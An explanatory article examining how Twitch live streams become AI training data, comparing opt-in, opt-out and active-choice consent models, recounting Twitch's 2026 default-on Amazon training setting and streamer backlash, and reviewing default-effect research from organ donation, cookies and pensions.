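# Live Streams as AI Training Data: Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent for User-Generated Video

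## How a live stream becomes training data, and what it means to consent

Live streaming is the broadcasting of video over the internet as events happen. Much of the live video on large platforms comes from ordinary users, who play games, make music, cook or talk to an audience from home. Twitch, which Amazon bought in 2014, specialises in this kind of video. Twitch (2023) reported 7 million people streaming each month and an average of more than 2.5 million active viewers. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram carry both live and recorded video.

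AI developers now want this material. A generative AI model, which produces text, audio, images or video, learns from a large collection of examples called a training corpus. The companies that host users' video already have such a collection. Some use it only with the person's permission (opt-in), some use it unless the person refuses (opt-out), and some offer no setting. Twitch chose opt-out in August 2026, when it added a setting for training Amazon's models and turned it on for every account. Whether such an arrangement amounts to consent depends partly on technical facts, especially how long a refusal can still have any effect.

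### What a stream contains

A typical gaming stream contains the words, faces and work of many people, but usually only one of them controls the account. The game fills most of the frame, a smaller window shows the streamer's face, and graphics on top display alerts or viewers' messages. The streamer talks almost the whole time, friends may join by voice or on camera, and music that belongs to someone else often plays in the background. Beside the video, a chat shows short, timestamped messages from viewers, so a joke can be matched to the moment that prompted it.

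Even minor parts of a stream can be useful as training data. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play video games from 40,000 hours of public gameplay video. They needed to know which buttons the player was pressing, which most recordings do not show. However, some creators show their viewers a small picture of a gamepad whose buttons light up when pressed, a habit that began among people who race to finish games. The researchers collected videos by 818 such creators and trained a separate model to read the gamepad, which identified the buttons correctly about 96% of the time. They used these readings to teach the main model which buttons to press, and masked the gamepad so that it could not copy from the picture.

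### From broadcast to recording

The streamer's software captures the game and the cameras and sends the signal to an "ingest" server, the entry point that Twitch's *Video Broadcasting Overview* describes for developers. According to Twitch, the signal then goes to a larger data centre, where machines transcode it, or convert it into several versions at different resolutions, so that a phone on a bus and a computer at home can both play it. Chat travels separately, and each message reaches Twitch's servers first, where software checks it against the channel's moderation rules before it goes out to other viewers. The platform therefore handles picture, sound and chat before any viewer sees them, while an outside company would have to scrape them, or copy them automatically from the website.

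If the streamer has enabled recording, Twitch also stores a copy as a VOD (video on demand), from which people can cut shorter highlights and clips. Twitch keeps VODs for 60 days for partners, 14 for affiliates and seven for everyone else, according to Dot Esports. If someone copies a VOD for training during that time, their copy can still exist after Twitch deletes the VOD.

In 2013 Twitch treated recording as a separate matter of consent. It made archiving opt-in, so broadcasters had to tick a box before the site saved their streams automatically. On the company's blog, Maestas (2013) advised broadcasters who did not make highlights to leave the box empty, and suggested that viewers who missed the recordings ask their favourite broadcasters to opt in. Storage was presumably part of the reason, since the recordings already took up 3.3 petabytes (3.3 million gigabytes).

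### From recording to model

Amazon has not said publicly how it would turn a Twitch stream into training examples. Its *Generative AI Development Disclosure* lists methods such as annotation, automated quality indicators and removing duplicates, but only in general terms, and does not mention Twitch. Other developers have published their steps in detail.

University researchers built a dataset from Twitch streams to train a model that writes chat comments, described in *Semantic Frame Aggregation-based Transformer for Live Video Comment Generation* (Fatima, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They chose 11 popular categories, took the most-watched streams of each week for four weeks, and downloaded the chat with a free, open-source tool. They then downloaded only the 30 minutes of each video that had drawn the most comments. They ran speech recognition on the audio, removed usernames, and converted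 each frame into a list of 512 numbers, partly to anonymise it. Finally, they cut everything into 30-second clips. The model reads the first 20 seconds of video and chat and learns to produce a comment from the last 10. The dataset covers 575 streamers, 438 hours and 3.2 million comments. The procedure has no step for asking the streamers' permission, and the anonymity is limited because the researchers offer the raw data on request.

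Commercial pipelines do similar things at a different scale. NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) started with 35 million hours of raw video to train a model that generates video of the physical world, mainly to help train robots. Software split the video at the cuts between shots and discarded anything under five seconds, which left more than 6 billion clips. Filters then scored the clips for image quality, motion, distortion and overlaid text, and a vision-language model, which takes in images and writes about them, made a last check. The same type of model captioned every five-second window, because a video generator must learn from pictures paired with words to respond to written requests. After near-duplicates were removed, about 4% of the clips remained, some 200 million. The order of these steps has changed little since. *Hy-Nomas* (2026)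 cuts video into five-minute segments before looking for shots, and *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026) adds a safety filter before captioning.

Most gaming streams would fail NVIDIA's filters, which reject overlaid text, video inside video, and video games. Those same features made such footage useful to Magne and colleagues, so a stream's value as training data depends heavily on what the model is for.

During training, software mixes a clip with random noise and gives the model the result along with the caption. The model predicts how to get from the noise back to the clip, and the software adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. NVIDIA's two models have 2 billion and 14 billion weights. Training on each clip adjusts the same set of weights, so no weight belongs to a particular streamer.

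### Where a refusal still works

It is easiest to exclude a streamer's videos before they are copied. A platform knows which account each video belongs to and can check that account's setting first. For outside scrapers, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend skipping websites that signal an objection, for instance through robots.txt, a file with instructions for automated visitors. The guidelines are a consultation draft from the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities. This approach does little for an individual streamer. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that the people who maintain a website, and so write its robots.txt, often do not own the material on it.

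Developers can still exclude material after collecting it, if they check the data. During 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered for AI, and removed them before training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). A filter can detect that kind of material from the content alone, but it cannot detect a streamer's refusal that way. To honour a refusal, the developer needs a record linking each clip to the account it came from, and stripping out usernames, a sensible privacy measure, can destroy that link. If another channel has re-uploaded a clip, removing the original also leaves the copy in the data.

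The EDPB accepts that, with current technology, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. They can train a new model without the data or try machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a finished model. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) cites guidance from France's data protection authority under which developers who still have the dataset would retrain periodically to honour erasure requests, where the burden is proportionate. Because removal is difficult, opt-out settings tend to apply only to later training. On its help page, as quoted in LiveReacting's *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026), Twitch promises only to keep a streamer's content out of "future training".

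### Running AI on a stream and training on it

Twitch also uses AI on streams in ways that no setting turns off. Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams* reported that Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, told streamers the company transcribes nearly all the audio on the site. The transcripts are used for stream summaries and to help AutoMod, the moderation tool. In these cases, a finished model processes the stream to produce something about it, such as a caption or a warning, without changing its weights. Training changes the weights, and the changed model may serve customers who have never heard of the streamer.

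Twitch says the difference is that AutoMod and captions process a stream without keeping it to train a model that generates new content. Engadget's *Twitch streamers can now refuse to let Amazon train its genAI models* reports that Twitch also argues against letting people turn off the safety tools, because one person doing so would make everyone else less safe. That is a good reason not to offer a switch for moderation, but a weaker one for help with sponsorship campaigns, which also falls outside the setting.

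The boundary is less clear than the explanation suggests. Twitch trains its own models for search and recommendations, so some training has nothing to do with generating content. Captioning a stream means running a model on it, but Twitch's own example of what the setting permits is using a streamer's audio to improve speech-to-text models, and therefore captions, across Amazon. A streamer could reasonably want captions but refuse to let their audio be used for training. For messaging services, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends separate choices for using an AI feature and for allowing training on that use.

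### The consent models

Under a no-choice policy, a company trains on what users upload and gives them no way to refuse. It typically relies on its content licence, the clause in its terms where users permit it to use their material. Google trains its own models on YouTube videos this way, though it says it uses only a subset. Engadget found no opt-out for channel owners.

Under an opt-out system, such as Twitch's, the company uses people's content unless they act to refuse. The setting that permits this use is already on when they first see it.

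An active choice is a prompt with no preselected answer that a person must answer before continuing. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to show one before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. That prompt concerns advertising, but a streaming service could ask streamers about AI training in the same way before their next broadcast.

Under opt-in, the company uses the content only after the person has acted to allow it. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes an opt-in setting for outside AI companies. The setting stays off until a channel owner turns it on and chooses which of them may train on the channel's videos. Any other rights holders in a video must also agree.

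A paid licence is permission in exchange for money. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for training rights, a figure PPC Land (2026) repeats from a lawsuit. The money goes to Reddit, although its users wrote the posts. Such a licence is an agreement between two companies, and it leaves open whether the users agreed to anything.

### When consent counts

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) adds that a real choice is one people can later revoke. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection act also requires a clear affirmative action, withdrawal that is as easy as agreeing, and generally fresh consent for a new purpose such as model training. The law does not always require companies to get consent. In Europe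 they may instead claim a legitimate interest, which involves a balancing test and a right to object. Still, these conditions fairly describe what most people mean by agreeing to something.

| Model | Informed | Specific | Freely given | Clear act of agreement | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | Possible, through a notice | No | No | No | Only by deleting videos or leaving |
| Opt-out | Only for those who notice the setting | Possible | Possible, if refusing costs nothing | No | For future training |
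| Active choice | Possible, if the prompt explains the use | Possible | Possible, if refusing costs nothing | Yes | For future training |
| Opt-in | Possible, if the setting explains the use | Possible | Possible, if refusing costs nothing | Yes | For future training |
| Paid licence | For whoever signs | Yes, by contract | For whoever signs | By whoever signs | On the contract's terms |

Being informed does not make up for the lack of a choice. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews with "reluctant data contributors", including a volunteer moderator who knew that her community's data was training AI and objected. She felt she had to either leave the community or put up with it. A streamer whose audience and income are on one platform is in much the same position when that platform offers no setting for refusing AI training.

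Under an opt-out system, a platform cannot tell whether a streamer who leaves the setting on is content with it, does not care, or has never heard of it. Clear notice would reduce this uncertainty, since someone who reads it and leaves the setting on has made a decision of sorts. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* favours opt-in because so many people do not know that their data is being collected for training. The EDPB holds that putting personal data on a public page is not consent to scraping, and it doubts that scrapers could obtain consent at all, because they have no direct relationship with the people concerned. A platform does have a direct relationship with its own streamers, who log in and have an address on file, but not with a guest or passer-by who appears in a stream.

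Opt-in does not guarantee good consent either. A YouTube channel owner who selects "All third-party companies" also gives permission to companies that are not yet on the list, so the consent is hard to call specific, and YouTube warns that it cannot control what a company ultimately does. Even a person who grants a narrow permission is partly guessing how it will be used, because no consent prompt can describe uses that nobody has thought of yet. *Can AI be Consentful?* argues that people who contribute recordings of their voice may be enabling synthetic versions of themselves that speak in ways they would reject.

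## Twitch: training for Amazon switched on by default

Amazon's interest in Twitch as training data was public about two years before streamers could refuse. In 2024 Mike Minton, then Twitch's chief monetization officer, said at a conference run by the technology news site The Information that Amazon was testing the use of Twitch content to train its AI models (The Information, *TikTok Shop, Twitch + AI, Ty Haney*). When someone asked whether Amazon trained AI on Twitch, he answered, "Yeah, for sure" (TechSpot, 2026). He added that this had to respect user trust and privacy rules that vary around the world. He also said Twitch would probably offer AI-made clips and chatbots for its communities, but would not say how soon.

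### From rumour to announcement

Twitch users were already arguing about AI by the spring of 2026. In May one of them posted a suggestion on UserVoice, Twitch's feedback forum: "Make all AI features optional, and opt-out by default." Despite the wording, the user was asking for an opt-in system, with AI features off until a person turned them on. Soon afterwards Twitch tested AI summaries for viewers who join a stream late, and GamingHQ (2026) reported that some creators wanted the company to work on moderation, spam and discoverability first. Mc Gillion (2026) reported in *Twitch CEO says AI can assist streamers, not replace them* that Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, told a conference in Aspen in June that AI was "trying to take humans out of the equation", whereas live video kept them at the centre.

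News of the plan came on 31 July from Zach Bussey, a streamer who also covers the industry in a newsletter. He posted that Twitch and Amazon were "apparently planning" to train generative AI on streams. Several sources had told him to expect an announcement in the coming months, and he thought creators might be able to opt out of some of the training. The video-hosting company WpStream quoted the post in *Twitch's terms of service never mention AI. Read them anyway*. It also described a thread posted the next day by the commentator ashnichrist, who urged streamers to ask publicly for an opt-in setting like YouTube's while the question was still open.

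On 12 August, Twitch's support account posted on X that it had "added a setting that lets you opt out" of having channel content used to train generative models across Amazon. The full text of the post appears in iPhone in Canada's *Twitch Facing Backlash as Amazon Uses its Content to Train AI* (2026). The post presented the setting as a new choice, and readers had to infer from the words "opt out" that their accounts already allowed training.

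Accounts differ on how the news got out. Hitmarker's *Twitch is using streamer content to train Amazon's AI models by default* reported that it surfaced through the post on X and that Twitch published no formal blog post. The plaintiffs in a class action over the setting allege that Bussey discovered it. According to PC Gamer, they also allege that Twitch sent no email, pop-up or announcement before turning the setting on for every account. Both versions could be true if Bussey noticed the setting shortly before Twitch posted. If the plaintiffs are right about the email and the pop-up, a streamer who did not follow the support account or the gaming press could have kept broadcasting without knowing about the change.

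### What the setting covers

The switch, called "Training for Generative AI", is in the "Security and Privacy" part of a user's account settings. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* reports that it is at the bottom of the page. Its label reads "Allow your channel content to train generative AI content models at Amazon." Turning it off on either the website or the mobile app turns it off on both.

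According to Twitch's help article, which LiveReacting quotes, "channel content" includes a stream and its chat, VODs, clips, highlights, and any text or images on the channel page. The setting applies to the whole channel, so a message typed in someone else's chat follows that channel's setting. Someone with two accounts must turn it off for each, and someone who broadcasts to Twitch and YouTube at once protects only the Twitch copy.

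When the switch is off, Twitch promises that the content "will not be used in future training" of models that Amazon develops and "whose purpose is to generate or synthesize text, audio, images, or video". This definition is fairly broad. Twitch gives improving speech-to-text as an example of training permitted when the switch is on, so it evidently counts transcription models as generating text. The definition would probably not cover a model that only recognises which game is on screen or sorts streams by topic. According to the label, Twitch and Amazon may still use the content for other purposes described in the privacy notice, so Amazon could presumably train such a model on a stream whose owner had opted out.

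Twitch promises to keep content out of future training after a streamer opts out, and does not limit this promise to future content. This suggests that opting out also keeps existing clips out of later training. But Twitch does not explain what happens to clips that Amazon has already copied into a dataset, or to a training run that has already started. LiveReacting found no procedure for withdrawing content from earlier training. A streamer who opts out in August may therefore be better protected than one who opts out in November, though streamers cannot check whether this is true.

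Some AI features, including stream summaries and automatic clips, have their own switches. In the help article, Twitch explains the lack of a switch for other features by saying that some AI "runs the service itself, the same way our servers and our code do". Insider Gaming's *Twitch Lets Streamers Opt Out of Amazon AI Training* paraphrases another part of the explanation as saying that users control whether AI helps them create content or grow their channel. This is hard to reconcile with the label on the training switch, which lists "streamer growth and monetization" among the uses that continue after a person opts out.

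Velasco (2026), in *Twitch Sparks Backlash For Enrolling Streamers In Amazon AI Training*, wrote that many users had turned the training setting off and found it on again when they went back to check. The problem seemed worse on mobile, but it also occurred on the desktop site. Velasco suggested turning the setting off, waiting a few seconds and refreshing the page. The game designer Steve Jackson, in *Twitch Users Beware*, repeated the warning and advised people to keep checking. Neither writer gave a count or a cause. A delay in saving the change would explain the reports and fits Velasco's remedy, so the reports are weak evidence that Twitch was overriding anyone on purpose. Whatever the cause, a streamer who turned the setting off once and closed the page could wrongly believe they had opted out.

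### The executives make their case

On the afternoon of the announcement, Minton, by then chief product officer, and Mary Kish, Twitch's head of community, answered questions for about an hour on the company's own show, *Patch Notes*. Aftermath's *Twitch Says Quiet Part Out Loud* gives the fullest account. Its reporter clearly sided with the streamers but quoted both executives at length.

Most viewers wanted to know why the setting was not opt-in. "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in," Minton replied. "That's honestly the answer." Viewers answered in capital letters that if no one would opt in, no one wanted it, and Twitch should not roll it out. Jackson later called the answer forthright but not honest.

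Minton was at least candid, and his prediction may well be right. But it justifies the default only if Amazon ought to have the material, which the viewers disputed. If almost nobody would say yes when asked, the setting is also a poor measure of agreement, because most of the accounts where it is still on must belong to people who would have said no or ignored the question. Minton's argument depends on how many streamers would agree and how much video Amazon needs, and he gave neither figure.

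He also seems to have meant that nobody would opt in for nothing. Velasco thought Twitch could have avoided much of the backlash by offering perks or payment to people who agreed. Similarly, Bussey told Tom's Guide in *'This feels much more like Amazon forcing the issue on them'* that platforms that give creators the option should at the very least offer to pay them.

Minton also argued that almost every content service in the world has training on by default, and that Twitch was unusual in letting people refuse. Kish added that leaving would not help, since other live-streaming services do the same. Their defence has some merit, since Google offers YouTube channel owners no way to keep their videos out of its own models, and Twitch gives its users more choice on that point. Minton also said that people could keep their posts out of Meta's training data only by making their accounts private,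 although Meta does accept objections from users in Europe. Bussey, a critic of Twitch's policy, agreed that training on creators' work is probably the norm.

A common practice can still be a bad one, and Twitch's choice of default helps decide what becomes common, because it is the best-known company in live streaming and likes to present itself as a leader. One viewer asked why, if generative AI was the industry standard, Twitch was not helping streamers fight it.

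The executives also argued that refusing Amazon would not keep a stream out of AI models. Minton estimated that 10 to 25 companies were building the largest language models, and thought it reasonable to assume that they used almost anything publicly available, "whether permitted or not". If a model had learned from someone's VOD, he said, the company responsible might not be Amazon. He admitted that he did not know this conclusively. Even if he is right, scraping by outsiders does not explain why Twitch should not ask streamers before passing their video to its parent company, the one use it can readily control. Scraping is a reason for Twitch to block scrapers, or to warn streamers that the switch protects them only in part.

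The argument that creators would benefit rested mainly on the better captions that Amazon might develop from streamers' audio. These would be a real gain, especially for deaf viewers and for streamers whose accents current software handles badly. On the stream, Minton cited a survey in which more than half of adults used AI every day. He acknowledged that anxiety and anger about AI were also at a peak, but predicted that companies would address people's concerns over time, as they had with earlier technologies. He said he would probably leave the setting on if he were a streamer, but conceded that he lived "in a bubble that is not your reality".

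Kish had already turned the setting off for her channel because she knew members of her community would disapprove if she left it on.

Her choice points to a weakness in the argument that training benefits streamers. A streamer who opts out still gets captions, and Engadget reported that Minton told viewers opting out has "zero impact" on how easily people can find a channel. So a streamer gives up almost nothing by refusing and would share in any improvement that other people's data made possible. Better captions give Amazon a reason to want the data and streamers as a group a reason to contribute it, but they give any one streamer little reason to leave the setting on. Minton also said that Twitch's current AI features run on existing models, not on whatever Amazon is now building.

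The executives also could not describe what Amazon was building. Minton said he was not responsible for Amazon's training and assumed that anything in a person's channel content could go into it. Kish called the permission "a broad stance" and did not think a list of 500 uses would help anyone. Most people would read five examples, even if few would read 500, but Twitch's help article gives only one. Someone who leaves the setting on agrees to whatever Amazon decides to generate, which could be a caption or a synthetic streamer.

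Finally, Minton assured viewers that Twitch does not sell their data to other companies that train models. This addresses a reasonable fear, because the written promise covers only models that Amazon develops. But he made the assurance aloud on a live show, and streamers have no setting that enforces it. He also said, "We're not profiting or making any money by selling your data." That claim is narrow, because Amazon owns Twitch, so it does not need to buy the video and will profit if its models improve. Ruling out sales to other companies did not answer streamers who objected to working unpaid for an AI company.

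Kish and Minton may have had little power over any of this. Kish described the opt-out as a response to the community's wishes. Bussey, judging from the stream, thought that Amazon had forced the decision on Twitch, which has never been profitable, and that Twitch might have negotiated the opt-out. Neither company has confirmed this. Minton told streamers that he was not speaking for Amazon and that some answers could get the company into trouble "in different ways around the world".

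### What Amazon had already used

Viewers also asked whether Amazon had already trained on their streams. Minton said he did not know what Amazon had or had not used, but he said that "Twitch has not been training models."

This is hard to reconcile with his answer in 2024, "Yeah, for sure." He could have known then that tests were under way but never learned the results, in which case both answers would be true. But the second answer left out what streamers most wanted to hear, which he had already told an audience.

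Several outlets claimed more than the public evidence supports. TechSpot wrote that Amazon had been training generative AI on Twitch content for years, and Tom's Guide wrote that streamers had unknowingly taken part for years. The public evidence is Minton's remark in 2024, which The Information reported as "testing". That could mean a few engineers trying out a small model on a few thousand clips, or a serious trial for a product that later went on sale. Amazon has not said which it was, whose streams it used, whether the tests continued after 2024, or whether any model now in service was trained on those streams.

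Published information does not make clear whether full-scale training has started since August. Twitch's help article says that content "may be used". On the day of the announcement, Aftermath wrote in *Amazon Wants To Use Twitch Streams To Train AI* that Twitch "is or intends to use" the videos.

When challenged on the policy, a Twitch account replied that "Twitch is not training GenAI models on streamer content." A streamer who read only this reply could easily have concluded that nobody was training on their videos. The reply does not strictly contradict the help article, which describes training by Amazon, Twitch's parent company, though Hitmarker called it a direct contradiction. However, the privacy notice that Twitch updated on the same day mentions using data to develop "our generative AI models and services".

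If Amazon did use someone's streams for training in 2024 or 2025, that person had no setting to opt out at the time, and opting out now can't prevent that earlier use.

### How streamers reacted

The most quoted measure of the anger is the vote count on a Twitch forum post demanding opt-in. Engadget reported that nearly 14,000 people had upvoted it within hours of the announcement. Aftermath found it at 13,000 votes that day and climbing fast as streamers shared the link. The post dated from May, so some of the votes may have come from the spring argument over AI features. Neither outlet reported the total from the day before the announcement.

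The proposal also went beyond the training setting, since every AI feature would be off until a user turned it on. Twitch reported 7 million people streaming each month in 2023, so even if all 14,000 voters were streamers, they would be only about 0.2% of that number. The votes and thousands of comments show that a large group objected strongly enough to find a suggestion forum, but not what everyone else thinks.

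On the stream, Kish said there was "no misunderstanding" about the forum post, and Minton told viewers, "We hear you loud and clear." Both encouraged people who objected to opt out.

Some users threatened to leave Twitch, and others tried to make their refusal visible. Minton had said that Twitch would not label channels according to their setting. Viewers had reason to want labels, because a channel's setting decides what happens to their messages. Aftermath reported in *Twitch Won't Label Which Streams Are And Aren't Using AI* that by the next day streamers were adding their own tags, such as "AIOptedOut", "NoAI" and "NoGenAI". Chris Ball, a well-known streamer who broadcasts as Sacriel, used "NoGenAI". A streamer called Shania put a banner on her profile and said its purpose was to get people talking.

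Streamers apply the tags themselves, so a tag doesn't prove that a channel is not being used to train Amazon's models. If a streamer's setting had turned itself back on, the tag would be wrong without the streamer knowing. Aftermath was therefore too generous in thinking that the tags at least gave viewers a selection of channels that were certainly not being used for training. Viewers have to rely on the tags because Twitch, which knows every channel's actual setting, has chosen not to display it.

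### Since August

Twitch had not changed the default a month after the protest. LiveReacting, which sells streaming software, checked its quotations against Twitch's help article on 7 September and found the wording unchanged. On 11 September, *Twitch Plans To Shove More AI Down Creators' Throats* (Parrish, 2026) still described the training as something streamers had to opt out of.

Parrish was writing about a newer product. Bussey had reported that Twitch was testing an AI "Stream Coach", which would review each broadcast afterwards, tell the streamer what went well and what to improve, and recommend ways to engage viewers and make money. Twitch had not confirmed the test, which seemed to involve a limited number of users. Bussey did not say whether Twitch would also train models on the streams the coach reviews. Streamers were no keener on the coach than they had been on the training.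 One replied that she could already get feedback by talking to her viewers.

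## Would asking first yield too little data?

Twitch's defence of its default depends on Minton's claim that almost nobody would opt in, and on the unstated assumption that the few who agreed would supply too little video for Amazon to use. The default is necessary only if both are true. If one streamer in ten would agree, or if one in a thousand could supply enough video, Amazon could ask first and still train its models.

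Nobody appears to have run an experiment on streamers that sets the switch off by default for some, on for others, and makes the rest choose. Researchers have run similar experiments on organ donation, cookies and pensions, and the results partly support Minton.

### How far a default moves the answer

In a 2003 online experiment, researchers asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. Some imagined a state where people were donors only if they signed up, and 42% of them chose to be donors. Others imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they declined, and 82% remained donors. When there was no default and people had to answer, 79% said yes. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap.

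Opt-in therefore recorded only about half as many donors as a plain question did. This is the best evidence for Minton's worry, because it means an opt-in system can miss many willing people. But most people in this case were willing to begin with. In an earlier poll, 85% of Americans approved of organ donation, though only 28% had signed a donor card. Presuming consent therefore matched what most people would have chosen. If most streamers would refuse when asked a plain question, presumed consent is the wrong default for most of them.

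The gaps are even wider in national donor registers. In four European countries with opt-in, between 4% and 28% of people counted as donors, compared with 86% to nearly 100% in countries with opt-out. The higher figures include everyone who never objected, whether or not they had thought about it. Actual donations differed much less. After allowing for factors such as religion and hospital infrastructure, the researchers found that opt-out raised donations by about 16%. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed the later evidence and also found higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out, but they describe the default as one factor among many. Relatives and doctors can still prevent a donation, whereas software copies a streamer's clip without anyone asking the streamer again.

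Cookie notices are closer to the Twitch case, since they ask people to let a company use their data for little visible benefit. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling et al., 2019) tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. Some visitors saw a list of purposes with every optional box empty, and others saw the same list with every box ticked. Among those who submitted an answer, 0.16% accepted everything when the boxes started empty, compared with 83.55% when they started ticked. In records from about 2,000 other websites, provided by the cookie-notice company Cookiebot, the figures were 5.59% and 98.84%.

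An unchecked box on a list is about the closest these experiments come to a switch in a settings menu that is off by default. If Minton meant such a switch by "opt-in", he was nearly right.

However, Utz and colleagues also showed visitors to the same website equally prominent Accept and Decline buttons for the same cookies, and more people accepted than declined. The researchers suggest that people who are fairly comfortable with cookies will agree when asked but won't bother to enable them. Some people probably accepted out of impatience, though. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a notice said they did so because it annoyed them, and 16 thought the website would not work otherwise. A streamer trying to go live might press Yes for similar reasons.

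The position of the buttons matters too. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them consent pop-ups during their normal browsing. When the researchers moved the "reject all" button off the first page, acceptance rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. About 93% of interactions never went beyond that page. The participants were few and mostly students, but each answered 32 pop-ups, and the effect was large. The researchers concluded that anything people cannot immediately see "might as well not exist". Twitch's switch is at the bottom of an account settings page.

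### Asking everyone

A company that wants people's agreement can require them to answer yes or no. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a large American financial company that did this by accident. Until late 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the company's pension savings plan. Only about 5% failed to return it. The company then replaced the form with a telephone number employees could call to join, which made enrolment opt-in.

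Three months after being hired, 69% of the employees who had received the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to call. The two groups were similar in age and pay, and the company had made the plan slightly more attractive before the second group was hired, so the researchers think the true effect was larger. They could not separate the effect of having to answer from the effect of using paper instead of a telephone. The gap narrowed over time, but the second group took about 30 months to reach the enrolment the first had reached in three, which means opt-in had delayed many people who were going to say yes.

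The pension example makes active choice look more effective than it may be elsewhere, because the employer added at least 50 cents to every dollar an employee saved, up to a limit. Apple's tracking prompt is a harder test because users gain little by agreeing beyond more relevant advertisements. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt as effectively moving tracking for targeted advertising from opt-out to opt-in. Before it arrived, some people in the industry expected as few as 5% of users to agree, according to MediaPost's *Privacy Update*.

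The actual opt-in rate was higher from the start and has kept rising. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* reports 16% in May 2021 and 25% a year later. Adjust's *Mobile App Use Grew Globally In 2025 With Continued Move To Multi-Platform* (2026) reports 38% by early 2026, and 39% for games. Adjust's competitor AppsFlyer put the rate at 50% four years after ATT's launch, according to IT Brief UK's *Marketers embrace privacy, with 50% of users opting into tracking*.

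These figures should be treated as high estimates, because both companies sell services to advertisers and both leave out people who have set their phones to block every tracking request. AppsFlyer says it excludes these users because they never see the prompt, but for a streaming platform they would count as refusals. If a third of all users blocked requests, for example, Adjust's 38% would fall to about 25% of all users. Even so, far more people agreed to tracking than the industry's pessimists predicted, and their prediction closely resembled Minton's.

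### Willingness to train AI

People who agree to advertising might still refuse AI training, which may bother them much more. The clearest survey is from noyb (2025), a European privacy group that commissioned the Gallup Institute to ask 1,000 Meta users in Germany about Meta's plan to train AI on their data. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data.

The group was preparing legal action against Meta at the time, so it had an interest in a low number. The wording also matters, because someone who doesn't actively want a company to use their posts might still agree if it asked politely, and might agree more readily for captions than for synthetic video. The survey covered ordinary social media users rather than streamers, who may be warier because their livelihood depends on their voices and faces. It is still better evidence than the vote on Twitch's forum.

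In another experiment, people playing a bargaining game for money could choose whether their decisions would help train an AI. Most agreed, although most also chose not to read how the training would work. A few decisions in a game reveal far less about a person than years of streams, so the result is weak evidence of how many streamers would agree. But it does show that people have no fixed aversion to AI training.

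Some video creators have already agreed to let outside AI companies train on their videos. TechRadar's *Thousands of YouTubers are letting AI firms train models* describes a dataset that the data company Oxylabs built, without paying the creators, from channels whose owners had turned on YouTube's setting allowing this. Thousands of people are a tiny fraction of YouTube's channel owners, and many of the others have probably never seen the setting, so the number is a poor guide to how many would agree if YouTube asked them all. YouTube makes the permission status of individual videos public, so researchers could measure the opt-in rate by checking a random sample.

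More people might opt in if the offer were better. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that agreeing to training requires disproportionate trust, because the person must rely on the developer to keep to the terms indefinitely. It proposes letting people also control how their work influences a model's output and how that output spreads. A streamer might let Amazon train on her voice if she could forbid anyone from generating speech that sounds like her. Payment would presumably help too.

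Offering more options can reduce consent, however. Nouwens and colleagues found that adding detailed controls to the first page of a pop-up lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points. Most people accepted everything or nothing, and only 17 of 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies. A platform that wanted agreement for captions would probably do better to ask about captions alone than to give streamers a list of options.

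On this evidence, Minton's prediction is plausible for a switch that is off by default on a page few people visit, but doubtful for a prompt that everyone has to answer. No study gives an opt-in rate for streamers. For a plain, unpaid request about AI training, 1% to 10% seems a reasonable guess, with Apple's figures as an optimistic upper limit.

### Why leaving a switch on is weak evidence

Defaults work partly because people don't notice they have a choice. In the follow-up survey by Utz and colleagues, 20 of the 49 people who had not clicked on the cookie notice said they had never seen it. In the German survey, 27% of Meta's users had not heard of its plans for AI training, even after wide press coverage, and only about 40% remembered the notice that Meta sent. Among people aged 16 to 30, who make up much of the live-streaming audience, noyb found that 21% remembered it.

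Effort also matters, even when it is slight. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software, found that turning off AI training takes three to five actions on Snapchat, LinkedIn, X and Pinterest, where it is on by default. That takes a minute or less, but a person still has to decide to do it now rather than later. In a mathematical model by Carroll and colleagues, the time it takes to act on a decision varies from day to day. Waiting for a more convenient day is sensible up to a point, but people who give too much weight to the present keep waiting long after that. Waiting to turn off AI training seems harmless, since a streamer cannot see whether her videos entered a dataset that day.

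People may also read a default as a recommendation, assuming that whoever chose it had their interests in mind. And they tend to see the current setting as something they would lose by changing it, which makes the change feel like a bigger loss than it is. Both effects can influence someone who has seen the switch, understands it and could easily change it.

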